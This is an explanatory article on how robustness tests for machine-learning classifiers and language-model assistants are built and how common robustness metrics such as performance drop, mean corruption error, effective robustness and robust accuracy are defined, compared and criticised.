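# Testing the robustness of machine-learning systems without an agreed metric

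## What robustness means and how a robustness test is built

Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when its inputs or conditions change in a stated way. Engineers have long expected it of sensors, networks and computer programs, and they now expect it of machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from example data rather than rules written by a programmer. A robustness test deliberately changes something, such as a photograph, a sentence or the load on a server, and measures how much worse the system then performs. Researchers have proposed many ways to score the result, but no standards body has settled on one, so it helps to know how a test works before reading its score.

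For ordinary software, the meaning of robustness is fairly settled. IEEE, the professional body of electrical and electronics engineers, defines it in its software glossary as the degree to which a system works correctly when it receives invalid input or runs under stressful conditions. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, starts from that definition. For example, a web form that receives 31 February as a date of birth should reject it and keep running. In the 1990s, Carnegie Mellon University's Ballista project passed unsuitable values to operating-system functions and crashed some of the systems outright. Crashes are easy to identify as failures because a tester can see that the machine has stopped without knowing what the right answer would have been.

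When a car's model misreads a road sign, it still returns an answer in the usual format, often with a high confidence score, and the rest of the car acts on it. A tester has to know the right answer to recognize the error, and much of the difficulty of testing learned systems comes from this requirement.

### When behaviour comes from data

A programmer can write down the rule for identifying leap years, but nobody can write down the rule for telling a stop sign from a red advertisement. Developers instead collect labelled photographs and use a training procedure that adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs mostly match the labels. The resulting model contains no line of code about stop signs, so a tester cannot find a mistake by reading through it, and often has no written rule for what the right answer is.

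ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021), a joint technical report from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives two reasons why the usual ways of validating software do not always work for neural networks. The networks are hard to explain, and they sometimes behave unexpectedly because they are non-linear (a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output).

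Zhang and colleagues add several more differences. A flaw in a learned system may lie in the data, the training program or the underlying software framework, whereas a flaw in a conventional program lies in the code. Retraining on new data changes the system's behaviour, so a test result from March may not apply to the model that runs in June. Learned systems are also hard to test in small parts, because poor accuracy typically results from the data, training program and framework together. Unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, are still useful, but ISO/IEC (2025), in the technical specification TS 42119-2, apply them mainly to the code beneath the model. They add two further levels of testing, one for the quality of the data and one for the model as a whole.

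Machine-learning developers also tend to mean something different by "testing" than software engineers do. They hold back part of their data, run the finished model on it and report the share it gets right. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, object that such a score describes average behaviour on data much like the training data, and that it counts every example and every error equally. Scoring a stop-sign detector this way ignores whether a pedestrian is also in the picture, which is when a missed sign matters most. A model with 99% accuracy can still make dangerous mistakes in the other 1% of cases. Software engineers write tests for corner cases, the rare situations at the edge of what a system should handle, even though such cases barely affect an average.

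The objection is a good one, but the ordinary score is still needed. Robustness means keeping a level of performance, so that level has to be worth keeping. A classifier that answers "stop" to every image gives the same answer in fog as in clear weather, but it is useless. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, therefore treat good performance on familiar data as necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

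### The parts of a test

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a software test into four parts: an input, the system under test, the output, and the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. The paper's running example is a function that checks for leap years. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the oracle needs some source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year (it is divisible by 100 but not by 400) before it can give a verdict, in this case a pass. A robustness test adds a perturbation, which is a change to the input or its conditions, and usually a comparison between runs with and without it.

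In an invented example, a carmaker has a road-sign classifier, a model that assigns each photograph to one of a fixed list of sign types. A tester gathers 1,000 photographs of signs in clear weather, and people label each one with its sign type, such as stop, give way or 30 km/h limit. The classifier gets 960 of them right. A program then adds artificial fog to copies of the same photographs, reducing contrast and colour by a set amount. The classifier gets 840 of the foggy copies right.

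The perturbation here is the fog, and the test oracle is the label. There are two levels of verdict, which are easy to confuse. Each image passes if the classifier's output matches its label. The classifier as a whole passes if it meets a pass mark, a threshold that the tester has to set before the test. In ordinary software, a single failed test is usually a reason to investigate, but a classifier is expected to make some errors, and this one failed on 40 images even without fog. The simplest measure of the fog's effect is the performance drop, here 96% minus 84%, or 12 percentage points.

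The tester uses the same photographs twice so that only the fog differs. The draft standard DIS 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes test data made of such minimal pairs, two data points that differ only in the condition under study. New photographs taken on a foggy morning would also have differed in road, light and distance, making it hard to attribute the 12-point difference to the fog. The drawback is that artificial fog only resembles real fog.

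### The oracle problem

The road-sign oracle can reuse the label on each clear photograph for its foggy copy, because fog does not change which sign the photograph shows. Someone still had to supply the 1,000 original labels. Zhang and colleagues report that companies usually buy labels from labelling firms, which can be expensive, and that labelling often requires specialist knowledge. Labels can also be wrong. In TS 42119-2, ISO/IEC define "ground truth" as the value attached to a labelled item and add a note that this value need not match the real world.

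For many programs no such list of answers exists, and it is hard to find a reliable way to judge whether an output is correct. Testers call this the oracle problem, and it is older than machine learning. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) gives compilers, simulators and search engines as examples, and notes that people often call such programs "untestable". Zhang and colleagues repeat Davis and Weyuker's remark that nobody would need to write these programs if the correct answer were known. The problem is severe for learned systems because people build them for tasks where nobody has a formula. In its guidelines TR 29119-11, ISO/IEC (2020) calls it the main challenge in testing AI-based systems.

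Testers can partly make up for not knowing the right output by using partial oracles, which catch some wrong outputs without it. An assertion states a condition that every correct output must meet. For example, any year that a function reports as a leap year must be divisible by 4. Differential testing runs the same input through two programs that should agree and treats a disagreement as a possible fault. A metamorphic relation states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, a classifier should report the same sign type with and without fog. Checking this requires no labels, but a classifier that misreads a sign the same way in both versions would pass.

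Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defending an oracle's verdict. They ask this of oracles that involve language models, but it is a fair question for any oracle. For the foggy stop sign, one would point to the label given by a person who looked at the clear photograph. In light fog, that label justifies the verdict well. In fog so dense that no driver could read the sign, any answer other than "stop" still counts as wrong, though it is no longer obvious that the classifier is at fault.

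### Accidents, attacks and the domain of use

Accidental perturbations include fog, typing errors and the slight change of position between two scans of the same patient, an example from the standard 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023). An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make the system err. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe noise, too faint for a human to notice, that leads a model to label moles as malignant skin tumours. An attack can also be visible and physical, such as sunglasses on a face that a detector is supposed to find.

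An average score over many perturbations is much more informative about accidents than about attacks. Suppose there are a hundred faint ways to alter a stop sign, and the classifier withstands 99 of them. That is a good result against random dirt, but an attacker who can try all hundred will find the one that works.

A system's domain of use is the range of inputs and conditions it is meant to handle. Inputs are out-of-distribution if they are unlike those in the training data or come in different proportions. The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 gives the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. The recogniser's domain includes distant background talk, poor microphones and English technical terms, but not Austrian German. If the intended domain has equal numbers of men and women but 80% of the actual speakers are men, measured performance can change even though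 each voice may be of a familiar kind.

Usage varies. Ben Braiek and Khomh reserve "out-of-distribution" for inputs from fundamentally different domains and use "shifted" for unusual scenarios within the same domain. Under either usage, the carmaker has to decide whether fog belongs to the domain of use and write that down, because it cannot be determined from the photographs. If the carmaker offers the classifier for clear weather only, then 84% in fog is a warning to users about performance outside the stated limits, not a failure to perform as offered. The right behaviour may also differ outside those limits. According to the ISO/IEC draft, a system can achieve robustness by detecting the condition and handing control to a human operator.

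### Anomaly, failure and defect

The terms for things that go wrong are imprecise. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use "bug" both for a gap between actual and required behaviour and for the imperfection that causes it. Anyone who has to act on test results needs more precise terms.

An anomaly is any observed behaviour that departs from what the tester expected, whether or not it proves to be a fault. For example, the classifier might read a foggy stop sign correctly but with more confidence than it had on the clear photograph, which is worth noting but may be harmless. A failure is an output that is wrong according to the test oracle, such as reading a foggy 30 km/h sign as 80. A defect is a flaw in the data, model or surrounding software that causes failures. The misread speed limit might result from a training set with no speed-limit signs in fog.

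The number of failures need not match the number of defects. The 160 failures on foggy images could have one cause or twenty, and some may not point to a defect in the classifier if the labels were wrong. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but ISO/IEC warn in TR 24029-1 that the errors adversarial inputs expose in deep neural networks are not simple to fix, and that the known countermeasures are only partly effective.

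### An assistant with many right answers

The road-sign classifier has one right answer per image, and it will normally give the same answer if the tester runs it twice on the same image. An assistant built on a language model has no single right answer for each prompt (the text that the user types), and it can reply differently to the same prompt even when nothing else has changed. This is because a language model produces text piece by piece and, in the usual set-up, draws each piece at random from a range of probable candidates. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 lists non-determinism and poor specification among the features that make AI-based systems hard to test.

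A shoe shop, for example, might run such an assistant and accept returns within 30 days. A customer asks whether she can send back a pair after five weeks. A bare "no" is correct, and so is a paragraph with an apology and a summary of the policy. The tester puts two typing errors into the question and gets "yes". That is a failure under the shop's policy, but the typing errors may not have caused it, because the assistant might have answered "yes" to the clean question one time in five. The tester has to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often each gets a wrong answer. Ten runs of each would provide only weak evidence.

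The oracle also has to change, because matching the reply word for word against a stored answer would reject most correct replies. A rule can check for the one fact that matters, a person can read the replies, or a second language model can judge them. Mughal and Bilal point out that "LLM as a judge" describes a way of reaching a verdict but gives no reason to trust it. The judging model may have the returns policy in its prompt, or only what it learned in training. Their review covers 83 studies of language models that test software, not language models under test. Just over half of the oracles in those studies reached a verdict without a specification.

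People also don't always agree on what is correct. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that each software system has a single true oracle, since engineers and users may differ about the right behaviour. For example, two shop managers would agree about the 30 days but might well disagree about whether a bare "no" was too curt.

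If the assistant can also issue refunds, it becomes an agent, a system that takes actions in sequence. The tester then has to judge the state it leaves the shop's accounts in. In the draft, ISO/IEC treat this as a question of reachability, meaning whether an agent can get into a given set of states, and they caution that a statistical test can miss some of the sequences that lead there.

### The order of work

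The workflow in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 starts with the robustness goals, then moves through planning, running, analysing and interpreting the tests to a decision. If the system misses its objectives, the tester returns to an earlier step. For a classifier or an assistant, the work goes in roughly this order. The tester first specifies what the system must withstand and how well, for example how dense a fog it must handle and how large a drop in performance is acceptable. The tester then modifies existing inputs and generates new ones where the collection has gaps, while tracking coverage, meaning how much of the listed conditions the tests have exercised. Next, the tester checks each failure in case a bad label or an unreadable image caused it, and then documents the defects and any anomalies that remain unexplained.

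## The robustness metrics in use and what each measures

The fog test in the road-sign example gave a performance drop of 12 percentage points, but the same answers can be scored in other ways. The classifier kept 87.5% of its clear-weather accuracy, and its error rate quadrupled from 4% to 16%. All three figures are correct, but a supplier and a critic would probably quote different ones.

*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) describes robustness as a relative measure of performance. A score therefore needs a baseline, and the metrics in use differ mainly in which baseline they use. It can be the same system on unperturbed inputs, an older system, a population of other systems or the system's own previous answer. The metrics also differ in whether they average over all the perturbations or count only the most damaging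 one. Neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests have activated, is not a robustness metric because it describes the tests.

### Performance drop

Write $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}$ for the share of unperturbed inputs that a system gets right and $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{pert}}$ for the share of perturbed ones. Then

$$\text{drop}=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{pert}},\qquad \text{relative drop}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{pert}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

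For the road signs, the absolute drop is 12 points and the relative drop is 12.5%. The two numbers are close when clean accuracy is high and further apart when it is low. A fall from 40% to 28% is also 12 points, but the relative drop is 30%.

The tester needs only labelled inputs in both conditions, which probably explains much of the metric's popularity. ISO/IEC use it in the draft DIS 24029-3, where a lower drop means a more robust system. A system counts as robust if its drop stays below the pass mark.

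Measuring robustness by the drop in accuracy ignores the system's initial accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% with one that falls from 90% to 76%. It would call the 80% model more robust because it loses 5 points instead of 14. That is a consistent use of the word, but the 90% model classifies more images correctly in both conditions, so it would be the better one to install.

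### Answers that change

The drop is also a net figure. The classifier got 120 fewer signs right in fog, which could mean that 120 correct answers turned wrong, or that 150 turned wrong and 30 wrong ones turned right. A tester concerned about erratic behaviour would need to count the individual changes.

ISO/IEC describe a direct measure in which the tester states what should happen under a perturbation and reports the percentage of test cases that fail. For a text classifier, for example, the tester can swap neighbouring letters at random and check whether the output changes. This check needs no labels, because the tester compares the new output with the system's output for the original text.

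Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, apply the idea to sequences of images. They started from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and turned each validation photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames. In one kind of sequence the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier $f$ changes its answer:

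$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For random noise, where the frames have no natural order, the metric compares each frame with the clean image instead of its neighbour. Like metamorphic relations, the metric misses consistent errors. For example, a classifier that labels a stop sign "give way" in every frame has a flip probability of zero.

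### Mean corruption error

Averaging over many kinds of damage raises a problem of units, because some kinds are much harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich met it when they built ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 types of corruption, among them fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Their solution was to divide a model's errors by those of a reference model on the same images. They chose AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and remark that any baseline would do. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

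$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c.$$

People usually multiply the mean corruption error (mCE) by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scored 76.7. SqueezeNet made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (41.8% against 43.5%) but had a worse mCE of 104.4.

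Dividing by the reference error changes how much each corruption counts. According to the figures in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), AlexNet's average error is about 82% on images with fog and 56% on images with altered brightness. Cutting a new model's error by 10 percentage points therefore lowers its score by about 12 on fog but almost 18 on brightness. Brightness gets more weight because AlexNet's error on it is lower, not because anyone judged it more important. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error next to the mCE, which lets readers check whether the weighting affects the ranking. It also notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so a reference error from one version may not suit another.

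The mCE still mixes general accuracy with resistance to corruption, since a model that makes fewer errors everywhere gets a better score. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error first:

$$\text{relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

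The two versions can rank models differently on the same images. On JPEG compression, ResNet-50's corruption error is 77, which corresponds to an average error of about 47%, against 61% for AlexNet. But ResNet-50's clean error is only 23.9%, so compression adds about 23 points of error, compared with about 17 for AlexNet. Its relative score is therefore around 133, worse than AlexNet's reference score of 100. Across all 15 corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich took the relative scores as a sign that robustness in itself had declined from AlexNet to ResNet, even though the mCE had improved.

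### Effective robustness

If better models tend to do better under every condition, it makes sense to ask whether a particular model does better than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. Taori and colleagues answer this with a baseline drawn from other models. They took 78 ImageNet classifiers that nobody had trained specifically for robustness and plotted each one's accuracy on the standard test set against its accuracy on a shifted one, such as a fresh collection of photographs. The points lay close to a line after a rescaling of both axes. The line gives a function $\beta$ that converts a standard accuracy into an expected shifted accuracy, and effective robustness is the distance above it:

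$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

An ordinary model has $\rho$ near zero whatever its accuracy. Among the more accurate models, most of the clear exceptions were trained on far more data, and even their gains on the new photographs were small. A network trained on about 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it.

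*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), a study of models that learn from pictures and their captions, reports that changing the size of a training set while keeping its mix the same alters accuracy but not effective robustness. The metric excludes the benefit of having more of the same data, as its designers intended.

A positive score doesn't show that a change to a model was worth making. Taori and colleagues add relative robustness for this purpose, defined as the shifted accuracy of the modified model $f'$ minus that of the original $f$:

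$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f).$$

On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those built on ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. The training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that they got fewer frames right than the models they came from, even though they did better on the frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted.

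Effective robustness takes more to measure than the other image metrics because the tester needs two test sets with compatible classes and reliable labels, and enough comparable models to fit the line. There may not be enough such models for a road-sign classifier that only one carmaker has built.

### Robust accuracy within a radius

An attacker does not draw perturbations at random, so the average over them is the wrong quantity. Robust accuracy counts an input as right only if the system gets it right under every perturbation up to a stated size. For $N$ inputs $x_i$ with right answers $y_i$ and a radius $\varepsilon$,

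$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\|\delta\|$ its size. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) explains the usual ways to measure that size. The $L_0$ distance counts how many values differ between the original and the altered image. The $L_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. A small sticker on a sign alters few pixels a great deal, so it is small in $L_0$ and large in $L_\infty$. Faint noise over the whole picture is the reverse. When Taori and colleagues tested against adversarial inputs, the larger of their two $L_\infty$ limits was 2/255, so each colour value could change by at most 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

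A tester who has the model's weights can search for the worst perturbation using projected gradient descent. For each pixel, the software calculates whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the model's loss, a number that grows as the model moves away from the right answer. It then shifts all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds the radius, the software replaces the image with the nearest permitted one, which is the "projected" part of the name. It repeats these steps, often dozens of times and from several starting points. Once the model gives a wrong answer, the image no longer counts towards robust accuracy. If the search finds nothing, a better one might still succeed, so the reported figure is an upper limit on true robust accuracy and depends on the attack used. For this reason, RobustBench, a public leaderboard,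 prescribes both the attack and the radius.

The neighbourhood around an input can include rotations or nearby video frames as well as pixel changes. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture of a car that should still count as a car when rotated by up to 5 degrees. Taori and colleagues use video, and credit a classifier for a frame only if it also classifies the surrounding 20 frames correctly. Checking all 20 is easy and gives an exact worst-case result for those frames.

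A classifier cannot be perfectly stable on every input unless it always gives the same answer. Wang and colleagues relay an argument by Leino and others that a model with at least two possible answers must have a boundary between them, and that some tiny perturbation will always change the answer for inputs right beside the boundary. Leino and others propose letting the classifier decline to answer near the boundary, so that any two inputs given different definite answers are at least a chosen distance apart.

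### The smallest perturbation that changes the output

Instead of fixing a radius and counting failures, a tester can ask how far each input is from a change of answer:

$$r(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\}.$$

Measuring the smallest change that alters the network's answer gives a separate number for each photograph, so it can show which signs are fragile. Finding the exact value for a large network usually takes too much computation, so testers find lower and upper bounds instead. If a proof shows that no change of up to two brightness steps alters the answer for a stop sign, and an attack alters it with a change of six steps, the true value is above two and at most six.

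The attack shows only that one particular change of six steps alters the classifier's output. The classifier may still recognize the stop sign after a larger change, such as a uniform brightening by eight steps. Wang and colleagues state that every perturbation beyond the upper bound changes the output, but this is not true in general.

To score a whole system, the tester has to summarize the individual distances. Bastani and others, whose measures Wang and colleagues describe, use two numbers for a chosen radius. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose smallest perturbation falls within the radius, and adversarial severity is the average distance among those inputs. If five images have distances of 1, 1, 3, 6 and 9 steps and the radius is 4, the frequency is 60% and the severity is about 1.7. A lower severity is worse, despite the name, because it means smaller changes are enough.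 Wang and colleagues treat frequency as more important and use severity to separate models with similar frequencies.

Other methods estimate a lower bound statistically, from how steeply the model's output changes around an input. ISO/IEC advise using these only to compare models. An estimated bound lacks the guarantee of a proven one.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, apply the idea to the model itself instead of its inputs. Their classifiers use a learned table of probabilities, and the metric is the smallest error in that table that would change a given prediction. This is useful when the training data may be too scarce or come from the wrong place, such as when a medical classifier is trained in one hospital and used in another. It does not measure robustness to tampering with an individual input.

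### Probability of failure under random perturbation

Many testers have no attacker in mind and want to know how often ordinary disturbance will cause an error. They draw $M$ random perturbations $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_M$ from a stated distribution and count:

$$\hat{p}(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x+\delta_m)\neq y\big].$$

If 3 of 10,000 noisy copies of a stop sign produce a wrong answer, the estimated probability of error is 0.03%, and a confidence interval expresses the sampling error. The method works without the model's weights, but the choice of noise distribution must be defensible, because a probability estimated from noise that never occurs on the road isn't useful there. Under the ISO/IEC draft, a system passes if the estimate stays below a critical probability.

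Rare failures are hard to find this way. A test of 10,000 draws can produce no failures even if the true rate is one in 100,000, which matters if a fleet of cars reads millions of signs a day. Multi-level splitting can estimate the probability of rarer failures with the same amount of computation. The software records how close each noisy copy came to an error, keeps the closest ones (for example, the closest tenth), and generates new copies near those. If it takes four rounds to reach actual errors and a tenth of the copies pass each round, the estimated probability is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000.

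A low probability of failure under random noise is only weak evidence that a model will resist attacks. Random noise changes pixels in unrelated directions, so the effects largely cancel, while gradient search coordinates the changes so that their effects add up.

### Rewordings and repeated runs

For a language model, the natural perturbation is a different way of asking. Suppose that the shoe shop's tester writes 100 customer questions in three styles: polite, terse and misspelt. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the assistant answers question $i$ correctly in style $j$, with $N$ questions and $K$ styles, and let $\bar{c}_j$ be the accuracy for style $j$. The usual summaries are

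$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}c_{ij},\qquad \text{worst case}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min_{j}c_{ij},\qquad \text{spread}=\max_j\bar{c}_j-\min_j\bar{c}_j.$$

Suppose the assistant gets 90 of 100 questions right in the polite style, 85 in the terse one and 80 in the misspelt one, but only 65 right in all three. The average is 85% and the spread is 10 points. The worst case is 65%, well below the 80% for the worst style, because the assistant misses different questions in different styles. The shop can use the average to estimate what its customers will typically experience. The worst case matters more if a single wrong answer is costly, or if someone can keep rephrasing a request until the assistant agrees to a refund.

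All three numbers depend on the list of rewordings. Adding a fourth style can lower the worst case but cannot raise it, so worst-case figures from lists of different lengths are not comparable. The rewordings must also keep the meaning, because changing "Can I return these?" to "Can I exchange these?" may change the right answer.

Repeated runs measure something else. The tester sends exactly the same prompt $R$ times, reduces each reply to the fact that matters, and calculates the share of pairs that agree:

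$$\text{consistency}=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s}\mathbb{1}[a_r=a_s].$$

If eight replies are "no" and two are "yes", 29 of the 45 pairs of replies agree, so the consistency is 64%. An assistant that wrongly says "yes" every time scores 100%, because consistency does not measure correctness.

Chance variation between runs also distorts the worst-case score. If an assistant had a 90% chance of answering any version of any question correctly on every run, wording would have no effect on its accuracy. But with one run on each of ten rewordings, it would get all ten right for only about 35% of the questions, which would look like severe sensitivity to wording.

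### Metrics from a thesis on input sequence variations

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, argues that formal metrics for language models remain underdeveloped and proposes several. One of them, $R_{\text{class}}$, applies where the output is a decision, such as a verdict of "refund" or "no refund". It treats the model and a fixed rule for extracting the decision as a single function $h$:

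$$R_{\text{class}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq h(x')]\Big].$$

$B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of texts within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original text $x$, where distance might be the number of changed characters or a measure of difference in meaning. $R_{\text{class}}$ is the share of inputs for which the decision stays the same across every text in this set. It resembles robust accuracy but doesn't require the decision to be correct.

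The number of nearby texts grows quickly as more letters are changed. A 50-letter question has 1,250 variants with exactly one letter replaced by another of the 26, and more than 765,000 with exactly two. Testers normally search only some of these variants, so they can miss errors and give the system too high a score.

The companion metric $R_{\text{stab}}$ is for free-running text and works on the probabilities of the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Maloyan fixes a reference reply to the original prompt and compares, token by token, the probabilities that the model assigns after the original prompt $x$ and after the altered one $x'$, both times with the same beginning of the reference reply in place. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which with base-2 logarithms runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with nothing in common. For a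 reply of $T$ tokens,

$$R_{\text{stab}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(p_t(\cdot\mid x),\,p_t(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big].$$

The divergence can detect changes that $R_{\text{class}}$ misses. Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" 0.1 after the clean question, but gives "no" 0.6 and "yes" 0.4 after the misspelt one. "No" is the most likely answer both times, so comparing only the most likely answers shows no change. The divergence is about 0.09, and customers whose replies are drawn at random from these probabilities would see "yes" four times as often after the misspelt question.

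However, averaging over the whole reply weakens the metric. If the decisive word changes from a certain "no" to a certain "yes" while the other 49 tokens keep their probabilities, the average divergence is 1/50 and the input scores 0.98. The assistant would appear almost perfectly stable despite having reversed the shop's policy. Maloyan also warns that the value depends on how the tester obtains the reference reply, so comparisons between models need a single protocol. The metric requires token probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide.

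The thesis defines vulnerability, $V(h)$, as the average share of attacked inputs that lead to an output on a list of undesirable outputs. It proves that $V(h)\le 1-R_{\text{class}}(h)$ under two main conditions. The system must never produce an undesirable output on unperturbed inputs, and every attack must stay within the set of nearby texts. With an $R_{\text{class}}$ of 0.9, at most 10% of such attacks can succeed. If the system produces undesirable outputs on 2% of unperturbed inputs, the limit rises to 12%.

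The proof is simple and sound, but the bound applies only within a small neighbourhood. An attack that adds a paragraph of hostile instructions to a prompt lies far outside it, and Maloyan says that the bound does not cover such an attack. No comparable bound exists for $R_{\text{stab}}$. The thesis also defines a risk score, which multiplies an attack's chance of success by the severity of the result. Most other metrics here weight all failures equally, so misstating opening hours counts as much as paying out an improper refund.

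### Three models and several winners

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of metric matters. Three classifiers sort images into ten classes, with the same number of test images in each class. Model A is accurate but was not trained to resist attacks. Model B was trained to resist them, which made it somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Model C always gives the same answer, so its accuracy is 10% under all conditions.

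This hypothetical example uses a single corruption at a single severity. The reference model for calculating corruption errors misclassifies 10% of clean images and 40% of corrupted ones. For effective robustness, a line through many other classifiers predicts a corrupted accuracy of 78% at Model A's clean accuracy and 62% at Model B's.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 88% | 10% |
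| Corrupted accuracy | 80% | 78% | 10% |
| Adversarial (robust) accuracy | 5% | 50% | 10% |
| Drop under corruption | 15 points | 10 points | 0 |
| Relative drop under corruption | 15.8% | 11.4% | 0% |
| Drop under attack | 90 points | 38 points | 0 |
| Corruption error (lower is better) | 50 | 55 | 225 |
| Relative corruption error (lower is better) | 50 | 33 | 0 |
| Effective robustness to corruption | +2 points | +16 points | no comparable models |

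Model A has the best corrupted accuracy and Model B the best adversarial accuracy. Model C is useless, yet it has the best performance drop and would pass any threshold above zero under the drop rule in the ISO/IEC draft. Its flip probability is zero, its $R_{\text{class}}$ is 1, and its adversarial accuracy is 10%, compared with 5% for Model A. These scores are all calculated correctly but can still make a useless model look good, so each should be reported with clean accuracy.

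The choice between Models A and B depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do, and no metric contains that information. If every input were either clean or adversarial, Model B would get more answers right than Model A only if attacks made up more than about 13.5% of inputs. Few systems face attacks that often, but this calculation treats a successful attack as no worse than an ordinary mistake, and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

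The table below lists what each metric requires and what can go wrong without affecting the score.

| Metric | Inputs needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute or relative performance drop | Labelled inputs, clean and perturbed | A uniformly bad system scores well; gains can offset losses |
| Share of changed answers, flip probability | Related versions of each input; no labels | Steady wrong answers |
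| Mean corruption error | Labelled inputs for every corruption and severity; a reference model's errors | Mixes general accuracy with robustness; the reference sets the weights |
| Relative mean corruption error | The same, plus clean errors for both models | A uniformly bad system scores well |
| Effective robustness | Two labelled test sets; many comparable models | A model can score well and still get fewer inputs right |
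| Robust accuracy within a radius | Labels, a distance, a radius and a search method, usually with access to weights | Perturbations outside the radius; failures that the search missed |
| Smallest output-changing perturbation | A distance, plus an attack or a proof method | Correctness; how likely the perturbation is |
| Probability of failure | Labels, a realistic distribution and many samples | Deliberate attacks; very rare failures |
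| Average over rewordings | Rewordings with the same meaning; a test oracle | A few phrasings that always fail |
| Worst case over rewordings | The same, with repeated runs | Phrasings not on the list; chance failures look like effects of wording |
| Spread over rewordings | The same styles for every question | Different questions failing in different styles |
| Consistency over repeated runs | Many runs of each prompt; a way to match replies | Consistent errors |
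| $R_{\text{class}}$ | A decision rule, a text distance and a search over nearby texts | Correctness; attacks that add long passages |
| $R_{\text{stab}}$ | Token probabilities, a reference reply and a search over nearby texts | One decisive word in a long reply |
| Vulnerability $V(h)$ | A set of attacks and a list of undesirable outputs | Attacks and harms not on the lists |

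## Why no metric has become the standard

A standards body could pick one of the existing robustness scores and tell everyone to report it. Engineers have done this for other properties that depend on circumstances, such as water resistance. A phone design graded IPX7 has survived half an hour under a metre of water, whichever company made it.

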